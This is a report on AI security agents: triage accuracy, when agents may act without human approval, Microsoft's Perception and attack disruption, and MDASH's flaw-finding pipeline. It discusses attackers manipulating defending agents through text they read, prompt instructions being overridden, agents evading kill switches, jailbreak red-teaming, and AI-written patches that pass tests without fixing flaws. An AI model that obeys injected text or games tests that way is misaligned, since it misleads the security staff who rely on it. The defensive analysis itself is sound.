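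CrowdStrike concluded that "specialization beats scale". On 1,000 of the test alerts, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, about the same as the untrained Nemotron at 65.8%. But Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, had no training on CrowdStrike's alerts, while the small model was trained on 388,336 of them. The comparison probably shows the value of labeled examples. It doesn't establish that a small model would beat a current large one trained on the same data.

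Training the model to reason step by step made its confidence scores unreliable. By the time the model writes its verdict, its reasoning already supports that verdict, so it assigns the final word a probability close to 100% whether the verdict is right or wrong. The researchers therefore trained a second copy of Nemotron to read the alert, the reasoning and the verdict, and to estimate the chance that the verdict is correct. Without this training, the second copy's scores clustered around 0.73, and no alerts qualified for automatic closing.

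CrowdStrike's analysts were comfortable with software closing alerts automatically if 98% of the closed alerts were benign, or one real threat in every 50. On the validation data, the system could close 80.0% of benign alerts while meeting that standard. In the test week, it closed 64.8% of benign alerts, and only 90.8% of the alerts it closed were benign, so about one in 11 was a real threat. The confidence threshold had become much too lenient within weeks.

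CrowdStrike's blog post presents the 64.8% figure as achieved at 98% precision, but 98% was the target, not the precision the researchers measured in the test week. An older kind of model, which gave a label without reasoning, closed only 21.8% of the benign alerts but had 98.3% precision. Part of the improvement CrowdStrike advertises therefore comes from accepting lower precision.

The system did better at confidently flagging threats. It caught 53.0% of them in the test week, and 98.9% of those flags were right. But the accuracy of the flags depends on the share of alerts that are real threats. The scores on the 1,000-alert sample imply that this share was about 61%. If the whole test week was similar, then at the same error rates, fewer than a quarter of the confident flags would be right in a queue where one alert in 200 is a real threat.

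The analysts' 98% standard is also a poor measure when attacks are rare. An agent that closed every alert in that queue would be right 99.5% of the time but would miss every attack. It would be better to limit the share of real attacks that the agent closes, which works out to roughly 4% in CrowdStrike's test.

By 2025, CrowdStrike let customers of its triage product set their own confidence thresholds, according to Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage Aims to Boost SOC Efficiency* (2025). A company should use its own recent alerts to set separate thresholds for closing and flagging alerts, and check them regularly because its systems and the attackers change. Until it has set and tested these thresholds, it is safer to use the confidence score to prioritize alerts for human review than to exclude any from review.

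Reviewing a random sample of closed alerts is not enough to check an agent's work. In the example with 10,000 alerts, the agent closes about 9,750, including two or three real ones. A team that rereads 500 of the closed alerts has only about a one-in-eight chance of finding a real one. Staged attacks are more efficient because the company knows which alerts belong to them and can count how many the agent closed. But they have to resemble what a careful intruder would do, or the agent will look better than it is.

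## When agents may act without human approval

An agent's mistake about an alert does more harm when software acts on it immediately. An analyst loses a few minutes if an agent wrongly recommends isolating a laptop, but if the agent isolates it without asking, the owner can't work until somebody notices and reconnects it.

A company can limit an agent to giving advice, let it act once a person approves, or let it act first and have people review the action later. This choice can vary by action and device, so the same agent might isolate laptops without approval, ask before disabling an account, and only give advice about servers.

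An agent that is said to need human approval may still be able to act without it. *Azure Human Approvals* (Bertram, 2026), a guide for developers who build agents on Microsoft's cloud, describes three teams that all say their agents need approval. One team's system posts a request in a chat channel, but the agent doesn't wait for an answer. In another, the program that calls the agent fills in the approval field itself. Only the third team's agent stops before the action and resumes when an identified person decides. Buyers should also ask what happens when nobody answers. If the agent goes ahead after a request expires, it will act without approval at night in a company with no night shift.

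### Which actions can wait for a person

The table compares four common actions by how easily staff can undo them and how much disruption a mistake would cause. The last column is a judgement, and a hospital might reasonably choose differently from a shop.

| Action | Undoing a mistake | What a mistake disrupts | Sensible starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an alert | One click, but someone has to notice | Nothing visible; a real attack may continue | Advice, until tests show that the agent closes few real attacks |
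| Isolating a laptop | Minutes | One person's work | Act first, review soon afterwards |
| Disabling an administrator's account | Minutes, if another administrator can still sign in | Repairs, and perhaps the response to the attack | Approval, except on very strong evidence |
| Patching a server | Hours, if the server will not restart | Everyone who depends on the server | Approval and a planned time |

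Closing an alert is less safe than it looks, because nobody complains about a wrongly closed alert, whereas the owner of a wrongly isolated laptop will soon call the help desk. Administrators' accounts are difficult because attackers want them most, which makes waiting for approval dangerous, but staff also need them to fight the attack.

The choice between acting and asking depends on three quantities. Let q be the chance that the agent is right, D the extra damage a real attack does while the agent waits for an answer, and C the cost of a wrongful action that a reviewer would have stopped. On average, it is better to act at once when:

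q × D > (1 − q) × C, or equivalently D > C × (1 − q) / q

Suppose that wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500 in lost work. An agent that is right 99% of the time should isolate the laptop without approval when waiting would cost more than about $5. If the agent is right only 80% of the time, the threshold rises to $125. For a server whose failure costs $200,000, the thresholds are about $2,000 and $50,000.

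These prices are invented. The value of q also depends on more than the agent, since it falls when few alerts are real, as in the earlier calculation of precision. C includes only the mistakes that a reviewer would catch. If the reviewer approves everything, C is zero and asking for approval only causes delay.

### What Perception does on its own

At the July launch, Microsoft said that Perception could act at machine speed "while keeping humans firmly in control". Microsoft requires Perception to ask a human for approval before the most serious actions, so it can't take those at machine speed.

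David Weston, Microsoft's corporate vice president of AI security, expects customers to build trust in agents gradually before letting them work more independently. He said Microsoft still has to "earn the right" to make them more autonomous, according to Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026).

Triage and investigation can already start automatically, but the Attack Investigation Agent only recommends a response, such as isolating a device. In July, Futurum Group reported that the preview would not include autonomous remediation. It said reversible actions such as isolating a machine would be automated later in 2026, while riskier ones such as patching would still need human approval. When Microsoft announced the general release in November, it still described isolation as something the agent recommends.

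The rules for smaller actions are less clear. According to Microsoft's product page, "critical" and "high-impact" actions require approval, but the page defines neither term. TechRepublic pointed out in August that customers would have to work out which actions need approval. United Nations University, summarizing Microsoft's documentation, wrote that high-impact actions "can require" approval, which sounds more like a setting than a fixed rule.

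Customers assign roles that determine who can deploy, configure and use the agents. Anyone who can change the approval settings can give the agents more autonomy, so a company should guard that permission at least as carefully as the permission to approve an action.

Some press reports made Perception sound more independent than this. Axios wrote that the agents can "write and deploy software patches" and didn't mention approval in that sentence, though it also reported Weston's caution. SiliconANGLE used almost the same words about green agents but immediately added that high-impact actions need human sign-off. Redmond Channel Partner described the agents that companies deploy for their own work, not Perception's, as taking on increasingly autonomous roles. Microsoft's products monitor those agents.

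Perception therefore doesn't patch servers without asking anyone. Microsoft is partly to blame for readers concluding otherwise, since its launch post said that green agents "take corrective actions" and didn't mention approval there. Perception may well make minor changes without asking, depending on how a customer sets it up.

### Automatic attack disruption

Microsoft already sells a system, older than Perception, that contains attacks without human approval. Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Defender, combines signals from laptops, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, then identifies and contains the accounts and devices that the attacker controls. According to Microsoft's documentation, it acts only when the evidence from the whole incident gives it high confidence, so one suspicious sign is not enough to trigger it.

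The system uses several kinds of machine learning, including small language models, but it is limited to a short list of actions. It can disable an account, or "contain" the user, which leaves the account active but stops the attacker from using it on protected devices. It can also block communication with a suspicious device. The newest action, still labeled a preview in the documentation, isolates a device from most of the network but keeps its connection to security services so staff can investigate.

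Microsoft published a timeline of one such isolation at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. Defender isolated a computer 128 seconds after the first alerts. The decision took 102 seconds, starting the response took 14 and carrying it out took 12. Microsoft saw no further malicious activity on the machine, and no analyst had to act in the meantime.

The 128 seconds are counted from detection, not from the start of the attack. According to the timeline, the malicious file was opened in the hour before the alerts, but another table on the same page lists the two at about the same time. The case is also a success story that Microsoft chose to publish, so it shows how fast the system can be rather than how fast it usually is.

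Even fast containment may come too late. In another intrusion Microsoft described, Defender blocked an administrator's account, but the attacker had already exposed the credentials of the whole directory. The attacker then tried to reset passwords, including the blocked account's.

Microsoft says it keeps the precision of containment actions at 99% or higher, based on data from real use. At that rate, a company with 300 automatic containments a year should expect up to about three wrongful ones. Microsoft classifies the cases itself, using software and its own experts, and the figure doesn't count attacks the system missed. Microsoft's older claim that attack disruption saved 91% of targeted devices from encryption is closer to what customers want to know, but it also comes from the company selling the product.

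Even so, 99% is far better than the 80.1% precision of Microsoft's Dynamic Threat Detection Agent, based on customers' grades. The agent has a harder job, because it looks for activity that other software missed. But a system that is wrong once in 100 times can reasonably be given powers that a system wrong once in five times should not have. This probably explains why Microsoft lets the older software isolate a laptop, while Perception's investigator only recommends doing so.

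Attack disruption also shows how companies could give agents more autonomy in stages. Microsoft first runs each new detector in audit mode, which records results without acting on them, and then releases it gradually. Companies could do the same with Perception by having an agent only make recommendations for a few months and counting how often staff accept each kind. An agent that is nearly always right about laptops could then isolate them without approval, even if its recommendations about servers are still poor.

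### Wrongful containment and how staff reverse it

When attack disruption acts, a yellow banner appears on the incident's page and the action is added to a central list. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that staff can open the action there and release the device or enable the account again. Isolation also ends automatically after a time, which limits the harm if Defender isolated the wrong laptop. Automatic containment gives the security team more time to investigate, but an infected laptop may return to the network if nobody has investigated it before isolation ends.

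Accounts can stay disabled for much longer. In the Microsoft blog post *Level up your defense*, eyalh (2025) reports that security teams usually re-enabled accounts after reviewing the incident, but in one example 44% were still disabled two weeks later. eyalh takes this as a sign that nobody needed those accounts, and counts it as a benefit because attackers could no longer use them. That is plausible, particularly at universities, where old accounts accumulate. However, some owners may have been away, or the security team may have had a backlog. Asking the owners is safer than assuming they don't need their accounts because they haven't complained.

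Companies can exclude particular users, devices and internet addresses from automatic containment. Microsoft advises against this because an attacker who takes over an excluded account also escapes containment. But if the system can disable every administrator's account, a mistake could lock out the people who would correct it. A reasonable compromise is to exclude one or two emergency accounts, keep them out of daily use and raise an alert whenever anyone signs in with them. Under an older version of Microsoft's instructions, only Global Administrators and Security Administrators can configure attack disruption, so an ordinary analyst could not switch it off.

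### Speed against approval

The argument for letting agents act without approval is that attacks have become much faster. Microsoft said in a November post that a phishing campaign took about 14 days a year earlier, while comparable recent activity took 85 minutes and expanded from 10 targeted users to 3,000. If the only person who can approve containment is in a two-hour meeting, the attack could be over before they answer.

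But approval isn't always the main cause of a slow response. Microsoft's Dynamic Threat Detection Agent took a median of 28 minutes to investigate an incident, so another five minutes for approval would lengthen the response by less than a fifth. An analyst on duty could still interrupt an 85-minute attack. If two minutes matter, as Microsoft argues they did at QNET, the investigation itself is too slow and the company needs something like attack disruption. Speed is therefore the strongest reason to skip approval for quick containment on clear evidence, and a much weaker one for patching, where the company may already have waited weeks.

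The main argument for human approval is that people know things that aren't in the logs. An analyst may know that a colleague is travelling, or that strange activity on a server is a planned test. Approval also gives the company a named person who accepted the risk.

The objection to requiring human approval is that reviewers get tired. Obsidian Security, a security software vendor, lists "approval fatigue" as a characteristic failure of human approval, and "silent damage at machine speed" as that of full autonomy. Suppose an agent sends 200 requests during an eight-hour shift, and each takes five minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take almost 17 hours, so a single reviewer has to hurry. If 190 of the requests are right, a reviewer who approves all 200 without reading them is right 95% of the time. That record looks good even though one of the ten wrong approvals could take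 down the payroll system.

Letting an agent take minor actions without approval can give people time to review major ones carefully. If the agent can isolate laptops and make other small, reversible changes by itself, perhaps ten requests a day will reach a person, who can then spend half an hour on each if necessary.

Companies can also measure whether their reviewers are paying attention by occasionally inserting a simulated request that a careful reviewer would refuse and counting how many reviewers approve it. United Nations University advises testing approvals during realistic incidents instead of ideal demonstrations. A reviewer who does well on a quiet day may do much worse during a real attack, when requests arrive faster and everyone wants the problem to stop.

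### Why attackers would target a defending agent

A defending agent has strong permissions and reads material that attackers can write, so an attacker might try to make it overlook an intrusion or lock out the staff responding to one. An attacker might also want the agent's knowledge, such as Perception's map of accounts, permissions and weaknesses. The map is meant to find routes into the company, and a thief could use it to find them too.

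Human approval helps prevent a lockout because the agent has to ask first, but it doesn't help when a manipulated agent dismisses an attack, because there is no request to refuse. Approval also provides less protection if the reviewer sees only the agent's summary, since the text that misled the agent may have shaped the summary too. The reviewer should be able to see the original records, at least for serious actions.

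Software with a fixed list of actions can have the same problem. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), a SANS Institute paper warns that under certain conditions an attacker could use Defender's device isolation to disable all user accounts. One general protection is to limit how many accounts or devices a system can disable or isolate in an hour without human approval. The response to a real attack could also reach that limit, so the system should call a person immediately when it does, rather than just stop.

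Ordinary feedback can also create weaknesses. In Axios' *Microsoft injects AI agents into security tools* (2025), an agent wrongly flags a training email as phishing, and the security team tells it not to flag that vendor's messages again. This saves time, but such exceptions should expire, because criminals could later break into the vendor's email system and send phishing messages that the agent has been told not to flag.

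### Limited permissions, separate identities and rollback

The most reliable way to limit what a hijacked agent can do is to give it few permissions. An agent that can read logs but not change accounts cannot disable anyone's account, even if an attacker tricks it into trying. This works only if software outside the model enforces the limit, as Nvidia's OpenShell does, because an attacker may be able to override an instruction in the agent's prompt.

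Forrester recommends giving each agent separate permissions, even when several agents work as one system, and keeping agents from taking irreversible actions. In Perception, for example, a red agent could have permission to read the graph, a blue agent to isolate laptops, and a green agent to propose changes to servers. An attacker who manipulated one agent would not automatically get the powers of the others. But because the agents pass work to each other, a misled blue agent can still give a green agent a convincing but false reason to act, so the green agent's proposals still need checking.

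Each agent should also have its own identity. In 2025 Microsoft let customers choose whether a Security Copilot agent acted under its own username or as an extension of a person's account. The second option is convenient, but the agent may inherit permissions its task doesn't require, and the logs may not show clearly whether the person or the agent made a change. If the agent misbehaves, staff can't disable the account without locking out the person, a problem that a separate identity avoids.

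Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents* recommends using roles with the fewest permissions. A Global Administrator must approve access when a partner company's agent uses data from Microsoft products such as Entra or Defender. This is a sensible initial check, but an agent can end up with excessive permissions if its job changes and nobody removes the old ones.

In October Microsoft announced controls that can reduce an agent's permissions while it is working. The controls assess the risk of a company's agents and can block an agent from making changes, require human intervention or shut it down (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*). An agent can lose permission to change data but continue to read it (EconoTimes, 2026, *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks*). This is more useful than an off switch alone, since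 a company may not want to stop an agent that is investigating an attack in progress. But the agent could still leak the data it reads, so staff should shut it down if they suspect that an attacker controls it.

Futurum Group's Fernando Montenegro argued in November that a kill switch acts late and depends on detection, which agents can prevent. It is better to set tight limits beforehand and keep the switch for actions that get past them.

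Rollback means returning a system to its state before the agent changed it. Someone has to record that state before the change, and the agent shouldn't be able to alter the record. Reversing a patch may require a full copy of the server from just before the installation, and restoring that copy can erase orders or messages that arrived afterwards. Staff may also have to reverse related changes in the right order. Rollback can't recover data that an attacker stole after an alert was wrongly closed.

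Microsoft says that security teams can undo every automatic action that attack disruption takes. On its product page for Perception, it promises approvals and logs but doesn't promise that changes can be undone. Before customers let Perception act by itself, they could have it disable a test account and change a setting on a spare server, then see how long their staff take to reverse both.

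## How MDASH finds, proves and fixes software flaws

Perception changes systems that are already running, while MDASH, Microsoft's harness for finding security flaws, works earlier, on source code. Mistakes at this stage usually do less damage. A false alarm may waste a few hours of a developer's time, and reviewers can still catch a bad fix before any customer installs it.

### From a government contest to Microsoft

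MDASH grew out of the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked teams to build systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the August 2025 final, in which seven systems ran unattended for about 143 hours on open source programs. The organizers had planted flaws in most of the programs. A patch earned three to six points, while an input that triggered a flaw earned one or two, because a patch helps developers more.

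Together the teams found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. CyberScoop reported that the teams patched 11 of the Java flaws and none in C. Zhang and colleagues, who leave out five unscored projects, count 63 planted flaws and 25 real ones, of which the teams patched 12.

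Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize, according to The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025). It scored almost 80% more points than the runner-up, largely because its system kept working while close competitors' systems stopped partway through. Team Atlanta wrote afterwards that the contest had demanded "extreme engineering reliability" as well as new methods.

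Many of the planted flaws were not especially hard to find. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 with an ordinary fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program altered inputs until one makes it crash. They concluded that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. The contest is good evidence that such systems can work for days without help, but weaker evidence that they can find the flaws experts miss.

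Taesoo Kim, a Georgia Tech professor on the winning team, then joined Microsoft with several teammates. Kim also co-authored the contest study, though it openly describes the systems' failures. In the Microsoft interview *From research to reality*, Kim said the contest had influenced everything the group has done at Microsoft. One lesson was expensive because the team had used more than 100 billion tokens on a single OpenAI model.

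### From source code to a proven flaw

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*, the announcement from May 2026, divides MDASH's work into five stages: prepare, scan, validate, dedupe and prove.

The prepare stage takes in the source code and its change history. It indexes the code so that agents can look up where a function is and what calls it, and it works out where untrusted data enters the program. Code that reads messages from the internet, for instance, deserves more attention than code that draws a menu. Kim prefers conventional analysis tools for much of this because they are fast and cheap, whereas a language model would have to read every line. The stage produces a map of the program and a list of places to examine first.

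In the scan stage, auditor agents read those parts of the code and write up each suspected flaw, with the evidence for it, as a candidate finding. MDASH has more than 100 specialized agents, and many auditors look for just one kind of mistake. Kim explained that a model gets distracted when one long prompt covers every kind of flaw. A general agent also runs every time and catches more than half of all the bugs. The bugs it catches tend to be shallow, and the specialists look for the ones it would miss. Microsoft designs the specialists by studying past flaws and their patches.

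The findings then go to the validate stage, where other agents argue for and against each one. The dedupe stage merges reports of the same flaw, for example when a single patch would fix them all. Finally, the prove stage tries to write an input that triggers the flaw and runs the program on it. The result is a shorter list of findings, with a working proof of concept wherever MDASH could make one.

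The stages can use different models, with large ones doing the hard reasoning and smaller ones handling high-volume work. Microsoft reports in *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* that its small security model of the same name can handle up to 90% of MDASH's tasks.

### Why the agents argue

Kim's group based the debate on experience. When a security researcher reports a bug, the developer often replies that the program is meant to work that way, as documented. In the validate stage, one agent plays a defensive developer, and another plays an exploit writer who tries to show that the flaw matters for security. If they can't agree, MDASH marks the finding as less certain and checks it more thoroughly in later stages.

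This debate should work better than asking the auditor to check its own answer, which made triage agents less accurate in tests by Tsegai and colleagues. The debaters have opposing jobs, and Microsoft can run them on different models, which are less likely to make the same mistake. But they may still rely on the same faulty map from the prepare stage. Microsoft's posts on MDASH give no figures for how many false alarms the debate removes or how many real flaws it rejects in ordinary use.

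A proof of concept is much stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on anybody's argument. If the suspected flaw is in a PDF viewer, the proving agent makes a PDF file that crashes the viewer, and the developer can open the same file to see the crash. The crash shows that an input can reach the faulty code and create the conditions that make it fail, which a plausible explanation leaves open.

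In an invented example, a scan produces 1,000 candidates, of which 50 are real. The debate keeps 45 of the real ones and 95 of the others, so about a third of what remains is real. The prove stage then produces inputs that trigger 30 of the real flaws. Developers receive 30 proven findings, all of them real, and 110 unproven ones, of which 15 are real. A company that reads only the proven findings would miss a third of the real flaws that survived the debate, so it would do better to rank the unproven ones lower and still look at those in the most exposed code.

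The flaw must also be able to cause a crash. If a web shop lets customers open each other's invoices, the program runs as written and nothing crashes. Kim named two other kinds of flaw that remain hard for MDASH: side channels, which reveal secrets through things like how long a calculation takes, and departures from a formal technical specification.

Not every crash gives an attacker control of the machine. Kim called the difference huge, and in July the group was working on automatically generating full exploits to judge how serious a flaw is.

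### Two owners for one piece of memory

One flaw MDASH found, CVE-2026-33824, was in the part of Windows that sets up certain encrypted connections, such as those for virtual private networks. When a message arrives, this part of Windows keeps a record of it that includes the location of a small block of memory holding some of the sender's data.

The program copied the record, including the block's location but not the block itself, so two records pointed to the same memory. The code that handled each record released the block when finished, as if no other record used it.

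The flaw involves two parts of a program that each release the same block of memory. After the first release, the program can reuse that memory for something else, which the second release can then corrupt. An attacker who could control that corruption might run their own code with very high privileges without signing in. The flaw affected only machines set up to accept such connections, and Microsoft patched it in April 2026.

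The mistake is hard to spot because the relevant code is spread over six files. One file makes the copy, another releases the memory, and a third releases it again. Each looks reasonable when read alone. The best clue was similar code in one of the six files that did the job properly, with an extra step right after the copy. An auditor agent had to notice that this step was missing elsewhere, and the finding then had to survive the debate.

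This bug is good evidence for giving agents an index and a narrow task, but weaker evidence for using several models. Microsoft presents it as one that a single-model system would miss, but its explanation is mostly about the danger of reading one file at a time. A single model that can search the whole codebase could also compare the six files, and Microsoft doesn't report having tried one.

### What the tests measured

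Microsoft first tested MDASH on StorageDrive, a sample device driver it uses when interviewing security researchers. The driver contains 21 planted flaws, and MDASH found all of them with no false positives. Microsoft has never published the code, so the models are very unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But this was a single run on a small exercise, and a system that finds only 87% of such flaws would still find all 21 about one time in 20. Flaws planted for an interview are probably also easier to find than those left in Windows after years of expert review.

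The next test used old versions of two Windows components that still contained flaws Microsoft had confirmed over five years and since patched. MDASH found 27 of the 28 flaws (96%) in the component that manages a type of log file, and all seven in the component that handles network traffic. With only seven cases, even a system that finds 65% of such flaws would have a one-in-20 chance of finding them all.

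The larger of these two results has other limits. Microsoft partly credits it to a special plugin it wrote for that component, which builds log files that trigger suspected flaws. A customer with unusual file formats would have to write a similar plugin or accept a lower score. Microsoft also designed the specialized agents from past flaws and patches. *Defense at AI speed* doesn't say whether the test cases were among them. If they were, MDASH had an advantage that it won't have with new flaws. The paper also doesn't report how many false alarms came with the 34 correct findings. Microsoft warns that the results don't predict how many of the next flaws MDASH will find.

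Finding new flaws is a better test of MDASH than finding known ones. In May 2026, Microsoft disclosed 16 CVEs in Windows that its engineers had found with MDASH. Microsoft rated four as critical, all of which could let an attacker run code remotely. Six others could only make part of the system stop working. Most of the 16 could be reached over a network without a password.

The May figure includes at least two flaws that Microsoft had already patched in April, including the memory flaw described above. Microsoft said at the time that its April release did not reflect a significant increase in discoveries by AI, according to CRN's *Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*. Two flaws in a large release hardly contradict that. In May, however, Microsoft (2026) said that its own staff had found a greater share of that month's flaws than before, many with the help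 of AI.

The June group had 10 more CVEs, which Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* lists with their severity scores. Seven could allow remote code execution, and two of those scored 9.8 out of 10. The group included flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and in Hyper-V, which runs virtual machines.

These 26 flaws show that MDASH can find serious problems in code that experts have studied for years. Its efficiency is unclear because Microsoft doesn't report how many findings its engineers rejected or what the scans cost. Severity scores are also a weak predictor of which flaws attackers will use. TechInformed reported that the security company VulnCheck had identified 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools and found evidence of exploitation for only 14 of them, or 1.3%. That is close to the 1.4% rate for flaws in general. The rate may be low partly because owners patched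 the flaws before attackers could use them.

More evidence came in November from the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers using MDASH sent the project 59 bug reports, which led to 33 CVEs and 38 merged fixes. The researchers also built eight working exploits that let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. This is the most convincing result so far, because maintainers outside Microsoft judged the reports and accepted fixes for almost two thirds of them, and the exploits prove that at least some of the flaws were dangerous. Still, skilled researchers ran the tool and worked on its output, so a company with two developers and no security team shouldn't expect the same results.

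### Where MDASH loses real flaws

MDASH failed 52 of the 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark in which a system receives source code and a description of a known flaw and has to trigger the flaw. Microsoft traced 8 of the failures to the scan stage, 10 to the validate stage and 34 to the prove stage.

The scan failures often began with a vague description. In one case, the description was only that the program didn't check the size of some output when it found a tag, which could apply to many places in a large codebase. In another task, MDASH prioritized the wrong files and neglected the one with the flaw.

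The validate stage rejected some real flaws, and a correct finding could fail there because an agent had explained it badly. For one task, the auditor correctly found memory that the program used after releasing it, but wrote only that there was a "risk if any destructor or cleanup code attempts to free" it. The debating agents could not find a code path that did this, so they rejected the finding. When Microsoft tried again with newer models, GPT-5.5 named the line that released the memory, which gave the validate stage something concrete to check.

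Most failures came at the end, when MDASH had found and accepted a flaw but could not trigger it. Some programs read complicated formats such as video, fonts or PDFs, and reject a file with even a small error before it reaches the faulty code. In other cases, the program took too long to build, or a crash MDASH caused in its own copy did not occur in the benchmark's version.

Microsoft concludes that proving is the main bottleneck, in real use as well as on the benchmark, but the scan stage probably accounts for a larger share of misses in real code than the 15% on the benchmark. The benchmark includes a description of each flaw, which makes scanning much easier than when nobody knows whether a flaw exists. Its score also counts any crash as a success, even one from a different flaw, so some of the scan stage's misses may not appear among the 52. Microsoft's conclusion may be true of the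 flaws it knows about, but in real code, flaws missed by the scan leave no record to count, as failed proofs do.

With newer models, MDASH solved some of the 52 tasks it had failed. It solved 19 when GPT-5.5 and related OpenAI models did the earlier stages and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proofs, and 23 when a security version of GPT-5.5 wrote the proofs instead. In one task, the security version added code that displayed an important value inside the program, then kept altering the input until that value exceeded 128, so it didn't have to understand the audio format in full.

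All of these models are now out of date, so current ones may well do better. However, Microsoft reran only the tasks that MDASH had failed and doesn't report how many the old models would have solved on a second attempt, so some of the improvement could be luck. For real software, Microsoft plans to connect MDASH to OSS-Fuzz, a service that regularly fuzzes open source projects, and reuse its build instructions and sample inputs. It did not do this on the benchmark because the samples might have included the answers.

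### From a finding to a merged fix

A validated finding appears in GitHub as a code scanning alert, next to the proposed code change it concerns and in the project's list of security problems. In Azure DevOps, Microsoft's other platform for software teams, a finding can create a task for a developer or stop a build until someone deals with it. Showing findings in these platforms is sensible because developers tend to ignore tools they have to open separately. However, stopping a build is best kept for proven findings because a false alarm could delay a release.

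Findings also go to Defender, where the security team can rank them using information that isn't in the code. Microsoft (2026) announced at its Build conference that a link between Defender and GitHub could show whether the affected software is reachable from the internet and how sensitive its data is. A moderate flaw in a public payment page may then rank above a severe one in a tool that three employees use. Perception can also check whether the flawed software is running on the company's network.

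GitHub's Copilot tools then help generate and check a fix, which goes into a pull request for a person to review and merge. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft is using AI to find Windows vulnerabilities before attackers do*, reported that MDASH was finding flaws, proposing fixes and validating changes across Windows, with people still in charge. Microsoft's security response center also checks these Windows flaws the same way it checks flaws reported by outsiders. Microsoft describes a way to reverse a Windows fix that later causes trouble, without uninstalling the whole update.

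Attackers can use a list of proven flaws until developers merge the fixes and users install them, so Microsoft limits access to the findings by role. A company should be at least as careful with the proofs of concept, which save an attacker much of the work.

Access to MDASH was still limited in the autumn. In September, Microsoft offered it in its US government cloud, but only as a preview for selected customers and authorized partners, according to *Microsoft Brings 100+ Agent AI Security Scanner to Azure Government Partners* (Gonzales, 2026).

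### Patches that pass every test but are wrong

Finding a flaw is now often easier than fixing it properly. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple AI agents the planted flaws from DARPA's contest, along with inputs that triggered them. The researchers accepted a patch for review only if the program still built, no longer crashed on the input and passed its ordinary tests. Two reviewers then read the patches independently and found that 20 of one agent's 53 patches and 26 of the other's 57 were wrong.

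Some patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. When a program was stuck in an endless loop, for example, an agent would limit the number of rounds. Other patches fixed only one of the routes to the flaw. One patch for an image library stopped the crash but gave pixels at the edges the wrong color. Another stopped a crash by removing an instruction to release memory, so the program slowly used more and more of it. A hasty repair of the Windows flaw with two owners could easily go wrong in the same way.

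The agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and current models probably write better patches. The contest's full systems already did better in some cases. Team Atlanta's patches were right 83.8% of the time, while two other finalists were right less than a third of the time. Microsoft's posts on MDASH don't include a comparable figure for the patches MDASH or Copilot writes, although it would be more useful to customers than another benchmark score.

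Kim wants to test each patch by running an automatically generated exploit against it. This would catch a patch that doesn't stop the attack, but not one that gets the colors wrong. It also wouldn't show whether a slightly different exploit would still work. The more accurate systems in the contest tended to try several triggering inputs, fuzz the program again after the patch or have a model criticize the result. All three are worth doing, but patches still need a reviewer who knows what the program is supposed to do.

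Reviewers' time may then become the main limit. The two simple agents cost about $341 in model fees, while checking their patches took two person-weeks. Microsoft's October 2026 release alone covered 1,413 CVEs, according to Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026). Developers can make reviewing easier by asking the agent to briefly explain the cause of the flaw with every patch, and by sending back any patch whose code changes don't match the explanation.

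## Microsoft's security model and its benchmark scores

MDASH has language models read large amounts of source code, which is expensive. Microsoft built its small security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, to lower the cost. It launched the model in July 2026 with a score of 96% on CyberGym, the benchmark of known software flaws. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) put that score 12 points above Anthropic's Mythos, but Microsoft removed the 12-point claim when it revised the announcement on 13 August.

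### A small model for approved customers

According to Microsoft's model card, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash has 137 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but only 5 billion are active at a time. The model is a "mixture of experts", meaning its layers contain many sub-networks and each token passes through only a few of them. Each token therefore needs about as much computation as in a 5-billion-parameter model, but the computer still has to hold all 137 billion parameters in memory.

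The model can take in about 256,000 tokens at once, far fewer than a large program contains. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem et al., 2026) collected flaws from 139 open source projects and found a median codebase size of about 613,000 lines. At roughly ten tokens per line, that is about 6 million tokens, or 24 times the model's limit. MDASH therefore chooses which parts of the code the model reads.

To make MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, Microsoft trained a general model called MAI-Thinking-1, adapted it into a coding model called MAI-Code-1-Flash, and then fine-tuned the coding model for security by training it further on narrower material. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) lists tasks, some of them synthetic, in preparing code, scanning it for flaws, writing proofs of concept and patching. Microsoft also used reinforcement learning in working software environments, where the model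 attempts a task and training reinforces successful attempts.

Only approved customers can use the model, and only inside MDASH. These limits make misuse harder but also keep most outside researchers from testing the model without MDASH.

### Safety training and red-team tests

The skills needed to find a flaw and prove that it exists can also help an attacker. Microsoft trained the model to do defensive work such as patching and to refuse offensive work such as deploying malware. It also trained the model to forget material that could help with harm unrelated to cyber defense, such as developing weapons.

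Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own models to find their weaknesses, then tested the model. It measured dangerous abilities, including writing malware and developing complete exploits, on a network cut off from the internet. An automated system tried to get the model to bypass its safeguards, drawing on more than a million multi-turn jailbreak conversations. Security experts also tested the model by hand on realistic tasks, checking whether someone could combine several harmless-looking answers into an attack. An outside company separately assessed the model and reported no critical-severity findings.

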